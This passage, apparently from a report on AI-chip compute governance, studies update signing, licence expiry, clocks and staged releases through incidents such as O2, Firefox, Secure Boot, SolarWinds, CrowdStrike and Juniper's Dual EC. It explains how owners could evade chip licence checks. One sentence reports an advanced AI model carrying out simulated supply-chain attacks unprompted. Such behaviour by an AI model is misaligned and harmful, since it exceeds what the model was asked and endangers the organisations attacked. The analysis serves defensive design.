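A delay between signing and installation would give other people a chance to find what the signers missed, but only if someone is looking. Sky Mavis did not notice the Ronin theft for six days, so a two-day delay would have achieved nothing unless somebody had been checking the pending withdrawals. Someone must also have the power to cancel. If one approver can cancel alone, every approver has a veto, but if cancelling takes three of the five keys, an attacker who holds three can prevent it.

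Delays work badly for urgent repairs, because publishing a repair a week before chips install it would give attackers a week to study the flaw it fixes. A shorter delay for repairs would bring back the problem of harmful updates labelled as repairs.

A delay could also fail if the chip itself measured it, for example by counting clock cycles from the moment it received an update. A state that had stolen enough keys could sign looser rules, load them into its own chips and wait out the week in secret. To prevent this, the chips would have to require proof that the update had been public for the whole week, signed by someone other than the people who had signed the update.

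## Expired certificates: O2 in 2018, Firefox in 2019 and Secure Boot in 2026

An expired certificate can stop a fleet of devices without any theft, lost key or dispute. A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to whoever uses it, and it usually has an end date, after which software that checks the date will reject it. Renewal is routine, but somebody has to know that the certificate exists and what depends on it, and then install the replacement on every device in time. Ericsson failed to do this in 2018, and Mozilla failed in 2019.

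### A date inside a phone network

The British mobile operator O2 used Ericsson software to manage its customers' connections as they moved around. Ericsson had written a certificate into the software's code. When the certificate expired at 04:30 on 6 December 2018, the software failed and O2's data services went down. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other brands that used its network, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the communications regulator Ofcom. At times people also could not make calls or receive messages.

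O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but the team and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network. Data services on 2G and 3G were back by 21:30, and 4G returned between 23:30 and 03:12 the next morning.

In Japan, SoftBank detected the same failure nine minutes after O2's began. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that all its Ericsson packet switches, in both Tokyo and Osaka, malfunctioned. Customers lost 4G service nationwide for nearly four and a half hours, and the extra traffic also disrupted the 3G network. Both sites ran software with the same expiry date, so having switches in two cities, a sensible precaution against fires and earthquakes, did not prevent the outage.

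Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) attributed the outage to an expired certificate in two versions of its software. Ericsson told SoftBank that operators in 11 countries had the same problem. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) analysed data from hundreds of networks and found a sudden loss of 4G at only three operators, O2, SoftBank and Mobifone in Vietnam, so the effects elsewhere may have been milder.

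SoftBank recovered by putting an older version of the software back on its switches. Rollback protection might prevent this repair on an AI chip.

The software had run at SoftBank for nine months without any sign of trouble. Ofcom cleared O2 of breaking its obligations, partly because nobody had told O2 about the hardcoded certificate and O2's acceptance tests were not designed to find such a fault. The regulator now asks operators how they manage expiring certificates. A chip owner would likewise need the manufacturer to disclose every expiry date in the chip's firmware, including those unrelated to licences.

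### Firefox turns off its add-ons

Mozilla's Firefox browser accepts add-ons, small programs that extend it, only if Mozilla has signed them. Nearly all of the signatures depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired at the start of 4 May 2019, UTC. Add-ons then stopped working for millions of people, although Mozilla had known the expiry date and had already generated a replacement certificate that it planned to introduce (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*).

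Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) traces the delay to a misunderstanding about whether Firefox checked the expiry date. Mozilla had earlier switched off checks on the certificates of individual add-ons, which left staff confused about whether Firefox still checked the intermediate certificate. Their test plan did not include running the browser with the clock set to a future date, which would have revealed the problem.

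Each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once a day, so they did not all stop working at once. BTW Media reports that Mozilla issued its first repair at 2:44 am Pacific time, almost nine hours after the company learned of the failure. If the daily checks were spread evenly over 24 hours, about 40% of browsers would have made theirs between the expiry and the repair.

Any add-on that relied on the expired certificate would have failed the same check, so Mozilla sent the temporary repair through Studies, a separate system it normally used for experiments. To receive it, some users had to turn on telemetry, which reports how they use the browser. Mozilla later deleted the data it had collected from them since 4 May. Firefox 66.0.5 contained a permanent fix, and people with older versions could install one of two repair add-ons, depending on the version.

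### The Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot, written with capitals, is the standard form of start-up check on PCs. A PC's firmware stores a list of trusted certificates and signatures, a list of revoked ones, and the certificates needed to authorise changes to either list. Microsoft (2025) notes that all Windows devices have carried the same set of its certificates since Windows 8 introduced the feature. Those certificates date from 2011, and three of them expired in 2026:

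| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What Microsoft signed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the trusted and revoked lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' start-up programs and firmware for add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The program that starts Windows |

Any PC that had only the 2011 certificates needed the replacements Microsoft had issued in 2023. Microsoft began including them in Windows updates in May 2025, 13 months before the first expiry, and expected most PCs to install them automatically. Some PCs also needed new firmware from their manufacturers. PCs with unsupported versions of Windows would not get the certificates. Kundu reports in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that Dell and HP excluded many older models from their firmware updates.

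Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted that a PC without the new certificates would still start normally and install ordinary updates, but could no longer receive new protections for the start-up process. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) added that newer operating systems or hardware might eventually fail to load on such a machine.

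The PC keeps starting because its firmware still accepts a start-up program that Microsoft signed before the certificate expired. The expiry stops Microsoft from signing anything new with the old certificate. A Microsoft engineer called the dates "hard deadlines", but said that owners could still install the new certificates afterwards by the same procedure.

Secure Boot still blocks start-up programs signed with a certificate that the firmware lacks. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) warns that this can happen on PCs that have already switched to a start-up program signed with a 2023 certificate. If the owner resets the firmware to factory settings that don't include this certificate, the PC will not start until the owner restores the certificate from a USB stick.

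### What happened after June and October

Most of the problems administrators reported in July came from installing the new certificates. Microsoft paused the installation on some models with known faults until new firmware was ready, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026). Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) describes an administrator of more than 7,000 HP computers who reported that installing the certificates on a test machine always brought up the recovery-key screen for its encrypted disk. Going back to the previous firmware solved this. These accounts come from a Microsoft help forum, so they are a poor guide to how common the failures were.

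Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that Microsoft's engineers confirmed that a PC left on a shelf for months would receive the new certificates when it next connected to Windows Update.

After the October expiry, Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* still said that PCs were expected to start without interruption. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026), published in November, provides stronger evidence. It reports that PCs could still load old start-up programs after the expiry, including vulnerable ones that attackers had already exploited on fully updated machines. To block those programs, an administrator has to revoke the old certificate separately. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* tells administrators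 to check first that their machines are ready, because a PC that loses the old certificate before it has the new one may not start.

Microsoft thus avoided a mass shutdown but left dangerous old software in use. Some of the certificates that PCs use to connect to Windows Update will expire next, on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Windows Updateの証明書が2027年に期限切れ、影響を受けるOSと対処方法* (2026). A PC that has missed the replacements may then be unable to reach Windows Update to get them, though on supported versions of Windows its owner could download the update by hand.

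### Why a licence cannot simply fail open

O2's software and Firefox failed closed when their certificates expired, while Secure Boot largely failed open. Failing open suits Secure Boot because most PC owners want its protections and have little reason to avoid an update. A smuggler who owns AI chips would want to avoid a licence check, and could do so just by disconnecting the chips if they kept working without a licence.

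A chip cannot determine why a licence has not arrived. The authority may have refused it, a flood may have closed the authority's offices, or the owner may have unplugged a cable to block a signed refusal. Because an owner can always make a refusal look like an outage, treating outages more leniently than refusals would let owners get around every refusal. The chip therefore has to treat honest owners in a real outage the same way as owners who were refused a licence. Designers can still choose how harsh that treatment is and how soon it begins.

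#### Grace periods and early renewal

A grace period lets a chip keep working for a set time after its licence expires. For an owner who has been refused a new licence, this has the same effect as a longer licence, but it also lets the chip warn people that something is wrong. If Ericsson's software had shown an alarm for a month after the certificate expired, instead of failing at once, O2 would probably have had time to replace the certificate.

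Early renewal protects honest owners from outages without giving a refused owner any more time. Suppose a licence lasts L days and the chip gets a fresh one every r days. If an outage begins just before a renewal, the chip still has L − r days left, so every chip can keep running through an outage of that length. If the authority decides to refuse an owner just after a renewal, the owner's chip can run for L more days, whatever the value of r.

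| Licence lasts | Renewed every | Outage every chip survives | Longest run after a decision to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 0 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 7 days | 83 days | 90 days |

These figures assume that each new licence replaces the old one, so that owners cannot build up a stock.

The margin has to be long enough to find the fault, fix it and deliver the fix. O2 and Ericsson took almost a day, so a 23-day margin would have been ample. But if chips needed new firmware before they could accept new licences, even 83 days might be too short. Microsoft started 13 months ahead, and some PCs still couldn't install the new certificates when the first old ones expired.

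#### Slower chips and limited uses

A chip without a licence could slow down before it stops. If it ran at half speed for 14 days, an owner who had been refused a licence would gain seven days' worth of full-speed work. An honest data centre that normally used less than half its capacity might keep all its customers' services going, and the slowdown would make the missing licence hard to overlook. But a lasting slowdown to half speed would be a weak penalty, because an owner with twice as many chips could do as much work as before.

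The baseline ruleset in the flexHEG proposal restricts the kind of work chips can do instead of their speed. A hospital's chips could continue to run an approved AI model, while a laboratory's could not start a large training run. A variation based on Secure Boot would let chips with expired licences run any program that the authority had signed before the expiry, but nothing newer. Services already in operation would then survive a long outage. However, approvals would be hard to withdraw, as the old Windows start-up programs show, and flexHEG's pre-approved jobs have the same weakness.

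#### Staggered dates

If expiry dates are spread evenly over 90 days, about one chip in 90 reaches its date each day, and everyone else learns of the problem from the first failures. If half of SoftBank's switches had contained a certificate that expired a week later, the company might have kept a reduced 4G service running on them and repaired them before their certificates expired too.

Expiry dates should differ between data centres, or between large groups of chips within one, rather than from chip to chip. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work together, and losing a few every day could interrupt it as badly as losing them all. An authority could give some test chips an earlier date than any customer's, so that a mistake would show up there first. This would serve the same purpose as the future-date test that Mozilla did not run.

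But staggering licences gives no protection if they all depend on the same certificate. Nearly all Firefox add-ons, which came from thousands of developers, stopped working when one intermediate certificate expired. The authority would also have to stagger the expiry dates of its own certificates, and give chips the next one long before the current one expires.

#### Emergency extensions

An authority could extend existing licences in an emergency, as a majority of approvers could extend an update under flexHEG. The extension should need a fresh signature. If chips extended their own licences whenever they couldn't reach the authority, they would fail open, and owners would have a reason to attack the authority's servers.

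The extension has to reach the chips by a route that still works. Mozilla could send repairs through Studies, though not to every user, and Windows users in 2027 will be able to download the missing update manually. A chip authority could distribute extensions as ordinary files that an operator can carry into the data centre on a memory stick. It would need to sign them with a key whose certificate did not expire on the same day as the others.

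### Whose clock

A licence with an end date is only as reliable as the clock the chip uses. In principle, a Firefox user could have made the expired certificate look valid by setting the computer's date back a week. If an AI chip took the date from its server, the chip's owner could make an expired licence look valid just as easily, since the owner controls the server.

An owner the licence is meant to restrain can keep using a chip after the licence expires if the chip's clock is behind. A clock that is ahead makes a valid licence look expired and stops an honest owner's chip, so an attacker who could feed a false future date to a whole data centre could shut it down without using the signing keys.

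The chip could store the latest date it has received and reject any earlier one. This would limit how far an owner could turn the clock back, but a single false date of 2040 would make every normal licence look expired. The chip could also limit each forward jump to, say, 100 days, but after a year in storage it would then need several steps to catch up.

A clock inside the chip's protective enclosure would be harder to alter. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a second or two a day, which hardly matters for a licence that lasts months. But it needs a battery to keep time while the power is off. Without one, a restarted chip has no way to measure how long it was off. If its clock resumes from the last recorded time, the licence's end date becomes a limit on the hours the chip is switched on.

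The chip could instead ask a time service for the date whenever it starts. It would send a random challenge, and the service would sign the challenge together with the current date. The chip would then depend on the service to start, and anyone who held the service's key could sign a past date to revive expired licences or a future date to stop chips. That key would need as much protection as the key that signs licences.

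Petrie's meter avoids these problems by counting clock cycles instead of days. If an owner slows the clock that drives the chip's calculations, the allowance lasts longer but the chip does no more work. If a separate quartz clock measured a 90-day licence, an owner could run that clock at half speed and get 180 days of full-speed computing.

Metered licences also run out at different times in an outage, because busy chips use them up faster than idle ones. Chips that work equally hard on the same training run would still stop at about the same time. The main drawback of metering is that some chips could still have unused allowances under the old rules years after approvers tighten them. An end date can guarantee that old licences are useless by the day the stricter rules take effect, provided the clocks are right.

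A licence could have both an expiry date and a limit on use, and end when the chip reached either one. If a chip lost the date in a power cut, it could run on a small metered allowance, perhaps two days' work, until it received a signed time. The chip would have to store how much of that allowance it had used and keep that record across restarts. Otherwise, its owner could renew the allowance by restarting the chip every two days, and the chip would never need a signed time.

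## Updates that reached every customer: SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

An update that arrives on time can do even more harm than the late replacement certificates behind the O2 and Firefox outages. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, which makes network-monitoring software, installed updates containing a Russian back door. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows machines. These updates came from the companies themselves, so customers' computers had no technical reason to reject them.

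### A back door with a genuine signature

The US Government Accountability Office traces the SolarWinds intrusion to January 2019 or earlier. Its *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) says the US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the intruders seem to have tested their method in an October 2019 release of Orion, the company's monitoring software, and began adding the back door in February 2020.

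The intruders tampered with the build server, the computer that turns source code into the finished program. Their tool replaced one source file with an altered copy while the server was building Orion, then put the original back (CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*). A programmer who checked the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual, so the intruders didn't need to steal its signing key. The security firm FireEye examined one of the infected files and found a valid SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020 (*Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, 2020).

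After installation, the back door did nothing for about two weeks. It then collected information about the customer's system and contacted the intruders, who decided whether the customer was worth spying on.

According to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and said that fewer than 18,000 might have the infected versions. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the 18,000 figure counts downloads. Some of these customers never installed the update, so the number of installations is uncertain. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the back door could not contact anyone. From a sample of network records, SolarWinds estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims.

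A chip authority should worry more about the 18,000 customers who received the compromised SolarWinds update than about the 100 the intruders went on to target. The intruders wanted to spy, which takes effort for each victim and needs a connection. GAO points out that their access would also have allowed far more destructive operations. An update designed to stop machines on a particular day could affect everyone who had installed it, including data centres with no outside connection.

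SolarWinds investigated two customers' reports of suspicious activity, one with help from two outside security companies, and did not find the back door either time. A security firm discovered the first evidence in November 2020. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, 263 days after the date of the signature that FireEye found.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off machines with affected versions of Orion. An agency can run its network for a while without monitoring software such as Orion, but a chip cannot run without firmware, so the same order for infected firmware would shut down every chip that had installed it.

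The SolarWinds operation took a national intelligence service well over a year. AI systems may make such attacks easier. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an advanced AI model had, without being asked, carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through a supplier.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor from time to time, and between releases it sends out small files that describe newly discovered kinds of suspicious behaviour.

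CrowdStrike sent out a new version of one of these files, number 291, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to businesses that ran critical services.

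CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the file's format, which defined 21 inputs to compare, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Earlier versions of the file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new version required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the file because it was also designed for a sensor that supplied 21 inputs.

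The mismatch had been on customers' computers since 28 February, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. The release tests, a separate stress test and four earlier updates did not expose it because they all used the wildcard.

CrowdStrike let customers keep some of their machines one or two versions behind the latest sensor, and many did so to guard against faulty updates. But this setting applied only to the program. The small files went to every machine at once, because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new attacks and regarded the files as data rather than code. Microsoft certifies each new version of the sensor after it is tested with the files that exist at the time, so its certification could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later either.

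The sensor checked that the file was authentic. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), the sensor checks that it is connected to a CrowdStrike server and compares each file with a hash from that server. These checks protect against forged files, but file 291 was genuine.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later, but it didn't repair those that had crashed. The sensor starts early when Windows loads, so a computer could crash again before fetching the corrected file. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that organisations had to do this by hand on every machine unless they could automate it. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to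 help and released a repair program that administrators could run from a USB stick.

According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so those that did crash must have recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

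### What another signature would have added

If SolarWinds had required three executives to sign each release, all three would have received the same infected file from the same build server, much as Bybit's three signers all relied on the same altered web page. At CrowdStrike, two more signers would probably have relied on the same automatic checker.

An extra signature helps if the signer runs a check that nobody else has run. A signer who had loaded file 291 on one ordinary Windows computer with a recent sensor would probably have seen the computer crash within minutes. The same test would not have caught the SolarWinds update, which worked normally for its first two weeks and remained hard to detect after that.

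Engineers have other defences against bad updates. The table shows their likely effect on the two incidents and on harmful code that stays inactive until a date its author chose.

| Defence | SolarWinds | CrowdStrike | Code that waits for a set date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signing roles with expiry dates | Little help | No help | No help |
| Independent rebuilding | Would probably have exposed the added code | No help | Exposes code added during the build |
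| Public log of releases | Little help by itself | No help | Helps to trace the code afterwards |
| Release in stages | Little help | Would have greatly reduced the damage | Little help |
| Protected recovery copy | Helps with cleaning up | Would have avoided most repairs by hand | May restart chips that have stopped |

### The Update Framework: separate roles and expiry dates

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open specification for delivering software updates securely. It divides the power to sign among four roles, each of which signs its own short file:

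- The root role lists the public keys of all four roles and the number of signatures each one needs.
- The targets role lists the files that devices may install, with their hashes.
- The snapshot role lists the current version numbers of the other lists, so that nobody can give a device a mixture of old and new ones.
- The timestamp role identifies the latest snapshot. Its file expires soon, perhaps after a day, and needs frequent renewal.

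A device looking for an update first checks whether there is a new root file, which must have enough signatures from both the old and new root keys. It then checks the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in turn, and compares the update's hash with the one in the targets file. At each step it rejects a file that has expired or has a lower version number than one it has already accepted.

The root keys can stay offline in several places, with signatures required from, say, three out of five. The timestamp key signs so often that it usually has to be on a computer connected to the internet, where it is easier to steal. But a thief who had only that key could not approve a new program. Uptane, a standard that applies the same roles to the computers in vehicles, gives this as the reason for separating them. By contrast, someone who steals Nvidia's firmware key, or the single regulator's key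 in Petrie's licensing scheme, needs nothing else to sign false firmware or licences.

Expiry dates protect against a freeze attack, in which an attacker who controls the device's connection keeps sending it an old list that omits newer security fixes. The version numbers protect against rollback attacks, as the counters in chips do. According to an early version of the specification, someone who controls the connection can always block updates. The Update Framework only tries to make sure that the device detects the blocking.

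An AI chip's owner controls its connection and may want to freeze the chip's updates. Detecting the freeze then helps only if the chip responds by stopping or slowing down, which makes the timestamp an expiring licence. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant renewal "by far the most controversial part of TUF", because it deals with a fairly narrow threat. That threat is much broader when the device's owner may be an attacker.

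The secret extensions in the flexHEG proposal are also a kind of freeze attack, carried out by some of the approvers. Expiry dates cannot stop this attack, because the approvers who want to keep the old rules have the keys to renew those rules.

TUF also helps devices recover from fast-forward attacks, in which someone with stolen keys signs a file with a very high version number so that every later file looks out of date. Petrie's firmware licences have this weakness, and so do chips that count versions in fuses. Under TUF, the root role can replace the stolen keys, and devices then discard the version numbers those keys signed. Nobody can reset a fuse, so a chip designer who wanted the same remedy would have to keep some counters in rewritable protected memory.

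TUF would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack, because the company's staff would have added the infected file's hash to the targets list themselves. It could have helped afterwards by stopping an attacker from reinstalling the infected version on a repaired machine. TUF would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crashes either, because the 8.5 million affected computers would have completed every step correctly and installed the faulty update.

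### Rebuilding the software somewhere else

Reproducible builds would have helped SolarWinds more. The intruders had not changed the stored source code, so a clean computer that built Orion from it would have produced a different file from the infected one.

SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with different access credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to break into all three and make the same change in each. This gives much better protection against intruders, but less against a legal order or a manager who wants a back door, because one company still runs all three environments. A chip authority could also require two or three approvers to rebuild the firmware in their own countries, and its signing device could refuse to sign any file unless the hashes of those builds matched.

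The comparison is difficult because many build tools insert the current time into the finished program or process files in an order that varies from one computer to another. Two builds then differ even when nobody has tampered with them, and a real alteration could go unnoticed among the harmless differences. The engineers have to remove all of these variations first. They also have to use the same compiler, the program that translates the source code. If someone has tampered with that compiler, every builder will get the same infected file and the comparison will not reveal the tampering.

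Attackers who expected a comparison could put their code into the stored source instead. That would be riskier because reviewers could read the code, though a skilled programmer can make a deliberate weakness look like an ordinary mistake. The comparison gives the same result whether the harmful code acts immediately or waits for a set date.

Rebuilding would not have helped CrowdStrike, because every builder would have produced the same faulty file.

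### A public list of everything signed

A manufacturer could also record every release in a public log that nobody can change without being noticed. The log's computer hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash.

A chip can check that an update is in the log without having a copy of the log. The update comes with the neighbouring hash at each level of the log's hash tree, and the chip uses these to recalculate the final hash. A log with a million entries has 20 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash, the proof is only 640 bytes. An operator could carry it into an isolated data centre along with the update.

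The organisation that runs the log might keep one version for the public and another for a few chips. Outside witnesses can prevent this by signing the log's final hash only if the new log contains everything in the version they signed before. The chip would then require signatures from, for example, three of five witnesses. Witnesses do not judge whether an update is good. If three of the five were unavailable, chips could not install anything new, and a chip with an expiring ruleset might stop working.

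A release log records which releases a company signed and when. In the SolarWinds case, it would have listed the infected releases with all the others. A log is more useful if it also identifies the source code for each release, so that outsiders can rebuild the release and raise an alarm if the result differs. GAO found that missing records at some agencies limited the collection of evidence. A release log would have filled only part of this gap, because it does not record who installed a release or what the intruders stole.

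Logs could be much more valuable in the flexHEG proposal. If chips rejected every extension that wasn't in the public log, a few approvers could no longer sign one in secret and use it in their own data centres. The other approvers would see the entry and could object or stop complying themselves. The witnesses could also provide the independent proof of publication that a delay before installation requires. But a state that had defeated the controls on its own chips could ignore the log, since those chips would no longer check it.

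### Releasing an update in stages

CrowdStrike concluded that it should have released file 291 in stages. It now sends new files first to a small group of machines, called canaries, and then to larger groups, pausing after each to check for crashes and other problems. Customers can also choose when and where these files are installed.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to only 1% of the 8.5 million devices, about 85,000 would have crashed. That would still have disrupted some customers, but CrowdStrike could have stopped the release before the other 99% received the file.

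A chip authority would have to decide which owners receive an update first. Those owners would bear the greatest risk of a breakdown, and if the update contained a stricter rule, they would also lose computing power before their competitors did. States would suspect one another of arranging the order to their own advantage. The authority could choose data centres at random, while ensuring that every chip model was included, or pay volunteers to go first.

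The authority could avoid unfairness by installing a new rule in stages but activating it everywhere on the same day. But the early installations would then not show whether the rule worked, because it would be dormant throughout the release. The authority would need some test chips of its own on which the rule took effect immediately.

#### Harm that the first group doesn't reveal

A staged release of the infected Orion update would probably have gone smoothly. If the first group had been a random 1% of the 18,000 customers and there were 100 targets, the chance that the group contained at least one target would have been about 63%:

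1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Even then, that customer would have had to notice the spying, and customers who noticed something odd in 2020 couldn't find the cause. An attacker sabotaging one company's chips would be even harder to detect this way, because that company would probably not be in the first group.

Releasing an update in stages gives less protection if malicious code waits for a set date rather than for a set time after installation. FireEye found that the SolarWinds back door waited 12 to 14 days after installation. If a release took a month, such code would become active in the first group before the last group had installed it, which would give people some chance of stopping the release. Code that waits for 1 January would become active everywhere that day, whether the release had taken a week or six months.

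Setting a test chip's clock forward, as Mozilla could have done with Firefox, would expose a simple date trigger. If chips accept the date only from a signed time service, the service would have to sign false dates for the test. It should tie those dates to the test chips' serial numbers, so that nobody could use the false dates to stop chips in a real data centre. However, harmful code could read the serial number, recognise a test chip and stay inactive.

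CrowdStrike's mismatch shows that a staged release can miss even an accidental fault. The company had introduced version 7.11 of the sensor in stages, but nothing went wrong because no file yet used the 21st item. A file that did use it triggered the fault almost five months later. A chip authority would therefore have to stage every later ruleset as well as the firmware that reads it, even if the ruleset changed only one number.

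Another option is to keep some of the chips on the previous version for some months. Those chips would keep working if the new version stopped all the others. But they would lack the latest security fixes, and they would also stop if both versions contained the harmful code.

### A recovery copy that updates cannot overwrite

In 2018, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidelines for computer firmware (SP 800-193). They call for devices to protect their firmware against unauthorised changes, detect damage and recover from it. One way to recover is to keep a working copy of the firmware in memory that ordinary updates cannot change, and switch to that copy if the main firmware fails to start three times in a row.

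The guidelines cover firmware, but the same idea would also have suited the Falcon sensor. After three crashes, a computer could have started without the newest file and fetched the corrected one. Windows computers could already be recovered in safe mode, but someone usually had to start it at each machine. Automatic recovery would be especially important in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A later chapter considers how long such repairs might take.

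Recovery conflicts with rollback protection, because the recovery copy is usually older than the firmware that failed and will not start once the chip has raised its rollback counter. The chip could wait to raise the counter until the new firmware had run normally for a week. But during that week, an owner could restore the old rules by interrupting start-up three times.

To remove this temptation, the manufacturer could limit the recovery copy to contacting the authority, checking signatures and installing new firmware, perhaps while also allowing the uses in a baseline ruleset. An owner would then gain little by triggering it, and honest owners would get full service back when a repaired version arrived. The start-up code would also have to lock the counter before the main firmware ran, so that malicious firmware could not push the counter to its limit.

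The infected Orion servers would never have switched to a recovery copy, because they were running normally. A clean copy would have made the servers easier to rebuild once the attack was discovered, but GAO warned that the intruders might also have hidden access elsewhere in the victims' networks.

If dormant code stopped every chip on a chosen date, the recovery copy could restart them, as long as it did not contain the same code. A manufacturer that refreshed the copy with every update would soon put the harmful code there too. Updating the copy only rarely would avoid this, but any flaw in the copy would go uncorrected for longer.

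### Patching quickly and reviewing slowly

Most of these defences take time. Approvers need weeks to read source code, and a staged release needs pauses between the stages. But if attackers already know about a security hole, every day of review leaves the chips exposed.

A simple example shows how long it may be worth testing a repair before releasing it. Suppose that each day a hole goes unrepaired, attackers have a 0.5% chance of causing a serious breach. Suppose also that the repair has a 2% chance of containing a fault that stops the chips, that each day of testing has a 90% chance of finding such a fault if it is still there, and that a breach and a stoppage would be equally harmful. The first day of testing cuts the risk of a stoppage from 2% to 0.2%, or by 1.8 percentage points, but adds 0.5 points to the risk of a breach. A second day would cut the risk of a stoppage by only another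 0.18 points and add roughly another 0.5 points to the risk of a breach. In this example, the authority should therefore test for one day and then begin the release.

Delaying an update for a month to read its source code might reveal a hidden back door. If the chance of a back door is 0.1%, and the review would find it half the time, the review lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Leaving the hole unrepaired for that month creates a 14% chance of a breach. The review is therefore worth the wait only if a back door would do at least about 280 times as much damage as the breach. That would be an absurd assumption for most software, but a back door that gave a hostile state control of every AI chip in the world might do that much damage.

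The authority could release an urgent repair after a day of testing, then continue the review and replace the repair if it found a problem. The later review would not undo a theft that had already happened, but it might find a back door in less than the 263 days that the SolarWinds one went undetected. Routine changes can wait for the full review because the delay does not help attackers.

CrowdStrike had a slow route for program updates and a fast one for data updates, and a data update caused the crash of July 2024. A chip authority with two routes would have to limit what fast updates can change, for example to a few numbers within fixed ranges, and the firmware would have to reject any value outside those ranges without crashing. CrowdStrike's sensor lacked a check of this kind until six days after the crash. Many urgent repairs will need new firmware, though, and limiting values to fixed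 ranges can't make new firmware safe.

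## The same weakness in every device: Juniper firewalls and PKfail

SolarWinds and CrowdStrike sent harmful updates to machines that had worked well until then. A product can also be sold with the same weakness in every unit, and people other than whoever put it there may become able to exploit it. In 2008 the American company Juniper Networks gave its firewalls a random number generator with a possible back door. Four years later, an intruder changed one constant in the generator and could then read customers' encrypted traffic. The PKfail case became public in 2024. PC makers had sold hundreds of models with test keys marked "DO NOT TRUST", and someone had put the private half of one of these keys on the internet.

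### A generator with a possible secret

Juniper's NetScreen devices ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites such as two offices of the same company. Encryption needs numbers that nobody can guess. A device gathers a little physical randomness, and a program called a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long series. The generator keeps a secret internal number, its state, and calculates a new one at every step. A VPN device uses some of the output as secret keys but sends some of it openly as nonces, numbers used once at the start of a connection. An eavesdropper can see the nonces, so they must not reveal the rest of the output.

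The generator Juniper chose was Dual EC, officially Dual_EC_DRBG. It has two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve, a curve on which mathematicians have defined a way to multiply a point by a whole number. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by its state, s, to produce the output, and multiplies P by the same number to produce its next state. If someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q, then:

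d × (s × Q) = s × P

That person can multiply an output by d to get the generator's next state, and from that calculate all its later output. The generator discards a small part of each output point, so an eavesdropper on a Juniper device would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Anyone can choose d first and calculate a matching Q, but nobody knows a practical way to find d from P and Q alone. Q is in effect a public key and d the private key. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned of this in a 2007 talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, and pointed out that the published standard did not explain where Q came from.

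### What is known about the NSA

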